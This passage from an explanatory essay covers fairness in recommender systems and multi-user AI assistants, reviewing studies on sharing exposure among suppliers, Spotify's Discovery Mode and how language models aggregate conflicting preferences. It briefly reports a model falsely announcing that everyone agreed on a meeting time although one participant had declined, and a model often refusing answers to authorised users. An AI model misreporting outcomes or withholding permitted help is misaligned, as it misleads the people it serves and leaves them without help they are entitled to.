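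This method could be hard on anyone who usually gives way. If Cy's friends overrule him every week, his record shows him watching a wide range of films that he would never choose alone. The system classes people with such records as adaptable, so it would give his tastes less priority because he has lost so often. Records of real groups could show how common this is, but Mokhtari and Smits know of only two real datasets that contain both individual and group choices.

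### How small differences become large ones

On a platform, the people who supply videos, songs or job applications also gain or lose from the rankings. Suppose 100 viewers each get one recommendation, and two people, Pia and Raj, make videos. The platform predicts that each viewer has a 51 per cent chance of finishing Pia's video and a 50 per cent chance of finishing Raj's.

A platform that maximises total predicted engagement shows Pia's video to all 100 viewers, for an expected 51 completed views. Dividing the recommendations equally between Pia and Raj would give 50.5, so Raj loses all his exposure for an expected gain of half a completed view. This is a corner solution with constant returns, like the one that gave Ana all 12 hours, and it occurs whenever viewers' predicted tastes are similar. Personalised rankings spread exposure more widely only where the predictions differ between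 viewers.

Real lists have several places, and people are less likely to look at the lower ones. Researchers usually measure a supplier's exposure by adding up, over all viewers, the chance that each viewer looks at the place where the supplier's item appears. A common set of weights gives second place 63 per cent of the attention that first place gets, and third place 50 per cent.

The weights for a full list add up to the same total in any order. Suppliers' total exposure therefore gives the platform no reason to prefer one ranking to another, just as the sum of volunteers' chances didn't help to choose a citizens' assembly. A platform that wants to protect Raj has to consider how exposure is distributed among suppliers.

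### Three ways to share exposure

One method is to guarantee every item a minimum amount of exposure. FairRec, an algorithm by Patro and colleagues, sets this minimum at a fixed fraction of an equal share, and also tries to ensure that no viewer would prefer another viewer's list.

Another method adds to the objective a score for suppliers that penalises inequality. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) adds up powers or logarithms of everyone's welfare, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the power means. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the suppliers' score counts relative to the viewers'. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) instead uses generalised Gini rules, which give the largest weight to the least exposed supplier.

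The table applies these methods to Pia and Raj. In the last two rows, the viewers' and suppliers' scores have equal weight.

| Objective | Viewers shown Pia's video | Viewers shown Raj's video | Expected completed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total engagement | 100 | 0 | 51 |
| Guaranteed half of an equal share | 75 | 25 | 50.75 |
| Engagement plus logarithms of exposure | 62 | 38 | 50.6 |
| Engagement plus Gini-weighted exposure | 50 | 50 | 50.5 |

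With logarithms, Raj gets some exposure however small the suppliers' weight is. With the Gini version, his exposure can change abruptly. He gets nothing if the suppliers' weight is below about 2 per cent, and half if it is above that.

Guaranteeing Raj 25 viewers reduces the number of completed views by only a quarter of one, because viewers like his video almost as much as Pia's. If they had only an 11 per cent chance of finishing his video, the reduction would be 10 completed views.

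Do and colleagues treat each item as a separate supplier. If a platform does the same, a musician who cuts one long track into ten short ones gets ten guarantees instead of one. Treating each artist or company as one supplier avoids this, but suppliers can then open extra accounts to get more guarantees.

### Comparing whole distributions

The choice between these objectives depends on how much the platform should favour the worst-off. Do and colleagues begin with a weaker test, which uses generalised Lorenz curves. Each curve plots the running total of people's welfare, added up from the worst-off to the best-off. When the assistant gave Ana, Ben and Cy equal hours, their welfare was 12, 8 and 4, so the running totals are 4, 12 and 24. Maximin maximises the first total, and the last total is the sum.

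One distribution dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The idle assistant left everyone at 1, which gives running totals of 1, 2 and 3, so equal hours dominate that outcome. Giving Ana all 12 hours produces totals of 0, 0 and 36. These start below the totals for equal hours and end above them, so neither distribution dominates the other.

Do and colleagues call a ranking fair if no other ranking improves the viewers' curve or the suppliers' curve without making the other worse. This definition rules out pointless losses but permits a wide range of outcomes. Do and Usunier show that generalised Gini rules can produce every ranking that is fair in this sense, which the power family cannot always do.

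Some popular fairness objectives can make people worse off. One makes each item's exposure proportional to its quality, measured by its total predicted value to viewers. Do and colleagues construct cases in which this lowers viewers' welfare and also makes exposure more unequal. On dating or friendship sites, where the same people are both viewers and recommendations, a strong enough penalty for inequality can push everyone's welfare towards zero, including that of the worst-off person. Equalising only suppliers' exposure is safer because total exposure is fixed, so any exposure one supplier loses goes to others.

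### What the worst-off gain and the others lose

Do and colleagues measured such a trade-off using data from about 13,000 Twitter users. The task was to recommend friends, so each user gained both from the suggestions they received and from appearing in other people's. A user's welfare was the estimated chance of a mutual follow, weighted by the suggestion's position in the list and added up over both kinds of suggestion.

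| | Sum rule | Strong inequality aversion (p = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of the worst-off tenth | 120 | 280 |
| Total welfare of everyone | 17,000 | 6,400 |

The worst-off tenth more than doubled their welfare, but the total fell by over 60 per cent. Everybody else together lost about 67 units for each unit the bottom tenth gained. Some people are hard to match with anyone, so a strongly inequality-averse rule gives up a great deal of other people's exposure to help them, as maximin spent the assistant's day on Cy. Milder settings reduced total welfare less. As long as the total stayed above half its maximum, the method gave the worst-off tenth and quarter more welfare than a direct penalty for inequality did at the same total.

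Do and colleagues also tested rankings of 2,500 musical artists for about 1,900 users of Last.fm, a music service. When they allowed exposure to be very unequal, all the methods gave listeners the same total welfare. When exposure was more equal, with a Gini index of 0.5 or lower, their method gave listeners more total welfare than FairRec or the penalties did. Do and Usunier later improved on these trade-offs with Gini weights, in tests with up to 15,000 users and items. They expected this improvement because they were optimising the same Gini index that they used to score the results.

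All of these experiments used stored data, so they did not test how the new recommendations would affect actual listeners or artists. The researchers estimated people's preferences from past behaviour, treated the estimates as correct and calculated what each ranking would be worth. If the estimates understate how much people would like an unfamiliar artist because few have had a chance to listen, the calculation overstates how much listeners lose when that artist is promoted.

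The job-matching experiment on Wantedly Visit changed what real recruiters saw, but its effect on how many job seekers left was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Selling exposure on Spotify

Spotify, the music streaming service, lets suppliers influence its rankings through a programme called Discovery Mode, which it announced in November 2020. Artists and labels mark songs as priorities, and the recommendation algorithm becomes more likely to play them in radio and autoplay sessions. Spotify charges no upfront fee but has kept 30 per cent of the recording royalties from streams of those songs in those sessions.

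Spotify presents this as a way for artists without a marketing budget to find listeners. It doesn't guarantee plays, and it says the algorithm stops promoting songs that listeners don't like. It also reports songs in the programme gain saves and followers.

In June 2021, US Representatives Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson wrote to the company to warn of a "race to the bottom", in which artists feel they have to accept lower royalties to be heard at all. They also asked how artists would benefit if their competitors joined too.

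An example shows why that question matters. Suppose two similar artists each get 100 streams from autoplay, each stream pays 1 unit, and an artist who joins alone takes 50 streams from the other. That artist earns 70 per cent of 150, or 105, and the other drops to 50. If both join, the boosts cancel out and each earns 70. Each artist earns more by joining, whatever the other does, but when both join, they earn less than the 100 they started with.

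The real programme may do better than this if it leads people to listen for longer or helps them find songs they prefer, because there would then be more to share. Spotify's figures for participating songs can't show whether it does, since one song's gain may be a loss for another song that isn't in the figures. A better test would switch the programme on in some countries and off in others, then compare the earnings of all artists, including those who never joined.

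## Assistants that serve several people at once

A group recommender applies a rule that its designer chose. A general-purpose assistant that takes requests from a whole team often has no such rule for when the requests conflict. Each person on whose behalf an agent acts is called a principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with n principals as choosing the action a that maximises

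w₁U₁(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

among the actions that a policy permits. Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves person i, including whether it protects their private information, and wᵢ is a priority weight that someone sets from outside.

The policy rules out some actions before people's welfare is added up. The assistant may not favour a junior person's request over a conflicting one from someone senior, and it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

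This is a weighted sum rule unless the policy applies, in which case rank can matter more than welfare. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each ask for all 12 hours and Cy is the boss. The assistant gives him the whole day, so their welfare gains are (0, 0, 12), although Ana would have gained three times as much as Cy. The policy is designed to violate anonymity, because swapping two people's jobs changes who gets the help. Yang and colleagues use the fixed hierarchy as a benchmark setting and don't recommend it for real assistants. They warn that building in seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power, and they want users to be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

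### Following a policy

Models get little training in telling principals apart. Chat software usually has a single role for "the user", so developers have to put everyone's messages under it with names attached. RLHF also typically trains a model towards one reward.

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three office tasks. In the first, people of different rank gave conflicting instructions, and the model had to decide which to accept and then carry those out. In the second, it guarded a confidential resource, such as a salary database, against people who sometimes lied about their authority. In the third, it scheduled a meeting by asking people when they were free. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models.

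| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting private information | Helping authorised people | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 58.9 |

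GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it often failed to answer people who were entitled to an answer. Most models were also less accurate when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 with compatible requests to 86.8 with conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62. Models protected privacy less well in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

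Even the best scheduler failed a fifth of the time. In one failure, Llama-3-70B announced that everyone had agreed on a time even though one participant had said they couldn't make it. That person lost out because of a mistake, not because a rule called for ignoring them.

Language models played the colleagues in the access and scheduling tasks, so the scores may not carry over to real offices. The tests also measure how well an assistant follows an existing policy, but two friends choosing a restaurant have no such policy, and neither outranks the other.

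### When nobody has chosen a rule

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) studied this kind of choice. In each problem, two people rate five options and a model recommends one for both. Du made 1,000 problems from random ratings between 0 and 10, and another 1,000 from the ratings that pairs of real users gave films, on a scale from half a star to five stars. In 600 problems of each kind, the option with the highest sum differed from the option with the highest minimum. Here is one with random ratings.

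| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum rule picks C, which the first user rates at 1. Maximin picks D, which both rate at 4.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each responded to every problem under three prompts, for a total of 18,000 responses. The first prompt asked only for a joint recommendation. The second left the choice of rule to the users and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches could lead to different options. The third let the model choose an approach and asked it to explain that approach briefly.

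When the prompt didn't specify who should choose the rule, the models usually chose without asking. In the conflict cases, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one option 93.3 per cent of the time, Qwen 96.1 per cent and Claude 97.9 per cent. When users kept the choice, GPT-5.6 Sol picked an option once in 1,200 cases and the other two never did. Almost every response instead explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to decide. When users delegated the choice, all three models picked an option every time.

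The near-total deferral shows that the models ask when instructed to, and the results from the first prompt show that they seldom ask otherwise. Even with the instruction, they usually recommended an option if it was both users' favourite. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in every case, Claude in 98.5 per cent and Qwen in 82.8 per cent. But when the users had different favourites and the sum rule and maximin agreed on an option, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in only 1.0 per cent of cases, Claude in 65.3 per cent and Qwen in 20.3 per cent.

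The models also differed in what they recommended. The next table shows how often they picked the option with the highest sum in the conflict cases, as a share of the answers that committed to an option. In nearly all the other answers, they picked the maximin option.

| Model | Random ratings, no rule given | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, no rule given | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
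| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's choices look consistently utilitarian with random ratings, but are close to evenly split with film ratings. Delegation moved Claude and Qwen towards the highest sum in both settings. It moved GPT-5.6 Sol away from the highest sum with random ratings and made no reliable difference with film ratings. The delegation prompt also asked for an explanation, which may have caused some of these shifts.

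In the example with five options, all three models were allowed to choose the approach. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen recommended C, and Claude recommended D. Claude's answer matches maximin, but this doesn't prove that Claude applied maximin, because D also has the highest product of ratings (16, compared with 9 for C).

When Du told the models which rule to use, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials, so inability to apply the rules can't explain the differences. When the same prompt ran twice without a rule, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice in 8.0 per cent of 250 cases, Qwen in 10.0 per cent and Claude in 20.4 per cent. Presenting the options as restaurants or trips raised the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen to between 14 and 18 per cent, while Claude's stayed between 20 and 24. Which of two people gets their way can therefore depend on chance, the model they use and how they describe the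 options.

### Testing a claim of utilitarian bias

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* reports that most language models lean strongly toward utilitarianism. It put 20 models from 2025 in the role of a town's mayor, who assigns tasks to 12 members and pays a commission for each task, whether or not the member solves it. The benchmark measures each member's welfare by the number of tasks they receive. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini index of those numbers, and efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. The combined score for each run is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

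The researchers also tried some simple rules, which provide a check on the claim.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Members with the best returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (best combined score of the models) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (fairest model) | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
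| Hunyuan-TurboS (most efficient model) | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 High (worst combined score of the models) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All the models concentrated work on favoured members, with far less equal results than random choice. But they gained much less from this than they could have. The most efficient model was only 57 per cent as efficient as the simple rule that favoured members with good returns. On the combined score, 15 of the 20 models did worse than random choice.

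An allocator that aimed only at efficiency should have done better than this. The shortfall seems partly due to some models relying too heavily on members' initial profiles, which listed ability test scores but not running costs. Grok 4's allocations correlated at 0.88 with the profiles but only 0.26 with members' actual returns. When the researchers limited nine models to one sentence of reasoning, eight shared the work less equally, but only five became more efficient. Favouring people with impressive records can produce inequality without adding much to the total.

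"Utilitarian" is also a misleading name for this behaviour. If welfare means the number of tasks a member receives, each assignment adds one unit whoever gets it, so the sum rule doesn't favour the most able members. It might even favour the weakest, because a failed task can go to someone else, who earns another commission. The label makes sense only if correct answers benefit somebody, such as the town, but the benchmark doesn't count that benefit as welfare.

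The models had to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" with no guidance on how to trade one off against the other. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average in the models tested and lowered efficiency by about 6 points. The recipients were also language models, so no person gained or lost work, and the mayor had no information about the recipients' needs. The results are better evidence of how these models respond to a vague instruction than of how they would distribute jobs or medical care among people.

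### Which rule people want

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density, and earned a bonus that rose with their own harvest. The other three members were computer programs, although most participants believed they were people. An AI helper would also harvest trees, and the participant chose which of two principles it would follow. It could help the members who started with the worst fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best.

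Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others didn't. In four of the five studies, those who didn't know were more likely to favour the worst-off. In the largest study of the basic game, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. At that ratio, if half of the participants who knew their field favoured the worst-off, 72 per cent of those who didn't know would do so.

The researchers then moved participants to a new field and asked them to choose again. Some who had favoured the worst-off now stood to lose by that choice. Of these, 66 per cent repeated it if they had first chosen without knowing their field, compared with 30 per cent if they had known. Most people who had chosen the largest harvest and then moved to a poor field switched, and whether they had known their field at first made little difference.

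Harsanyi thought maximin reflected an exaggerated fear of the worst case. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in the choices participants made without knowing the field, while mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent. This gives Rawls some support, though participants explained their choices afterwards and may have been justifying them.

Support for helping the worst-off also depended on wording. In the fifth study, the principles appeared as charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B", and not knowing one's field had no significant effect on the choice. None of the studies offered maximisation with a floor, which did well in earlier experiments. They also didn't include a choice like Harsanyi's shoelaces example, where helping the worst-off achieves almost nothing.

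Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum rule with the Nash product. They asked American adults which of three health proposals was the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
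| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

When the Nash product and the sum rule selected different proposals, people who saw only the numbers chose the Nash product's proposal 54 per cent of the time and the sum rule's 17 per cent. The split was 76 to 12 among people who saw a chart whose areas represented the sums, although one might expect such a chart to help the sum rule. People also preferred the Nash product's choices to maximin's when the two differed.

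This doesn't mean that people multiply the groups' savings, and Moore and colleagues don't think they do. Participants may simply have disliked leaving a group with almost nothing, and a floor might then explain many of their answers equally well. The result of multiplying also depends on the zero point. If each group had already been saving $100 and the rule multiplied total savings, it would pick proposal two. The phrase "best compromise" may also suggest something everyone could accept, and asking for the "best use of the money" instead might have drawn more people to the sum.

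The rules may disagree less often in practice than in experiments designed to separate them. When the researchers applied both rules to existing data on moral judgements, the rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one dataset and in 89 of 12,600 in another about self-driving cars.

That may help to explain why the choice of welfare function made no reliable difference in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained a language model to write statements that people with different political and moral opinions could endorse. The model drafted several statements from the written opinions of a group's members, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft. A welfare function then combined the predictions to rank the drafts, using the sum rule,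 the Nash product or a Rawlsian rule.

When the researchers secretly wrote a statement from only some members' opinions, the excluded members were more likely to disagree with it. If the model has everyone's opinion, the different welfare functions may favor similar statements, because a statement can often be changed to suit one person without losing the others' support.

### Asking the users or setting a default

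Du shows that a model can explain what each rule would lead to and let the users decide. This respects the people affected, and they may know things their ratings leave out, such as who chose last time.

But asking for a rule can just move the conflict from the options to the rules. In the example with five options, the sum rule gives the first user 1 and the second 9, while maximin gives each of them 4. Once they have seen the ratings, each can work out which rule gives them the option they want. If only one of them is talking to the assistant, asking "the user" lets that person decide.

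Agreeing on a rule before the options are known avoids some of this. Friends who often eat together can't be sure who will be in the minority next time, so they are a little like the participants who didn't know their field. Agreeing in advance works less well for the only vegetarian in the group, who already knows which rule will help.

Asking every time also wastes effort if the rules usually agree. An assistant that has everyone's ratings could apply a few rules and ask only when the results differ. It would need a clear instruction to do this. When users kept the choice for themselves and had different favourites, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always held back from choosing, even if the same option was best under both the sum rule and maximin.

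A fixed default is faster and more predictable. Someone who keeps losing can find out why and object, which is hard if the model's choice changes when the prompt runs again. But one developer would then settle disputes among many people who never agreed to the rule. The experiments give that developer only limited guidance. People favoured helping the worst-off over maximising the total when those were the only choices, and favoured the Nash product over both in the health scenarios, but majority support for a rule doesn't show that it treats the people who lose under it fairly.

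For everyday choices, a published default rule that avoids options anyone rates very low seems better than letting the model choose the rule, as long as the group can change the default in advance. If someone stands to lose a lot, the assistant should explain the options and ask everyone affected, including anyone who isn't in the conversation. If they also disagree about the rule, taking turns or tossing a coin may be easier to accept.
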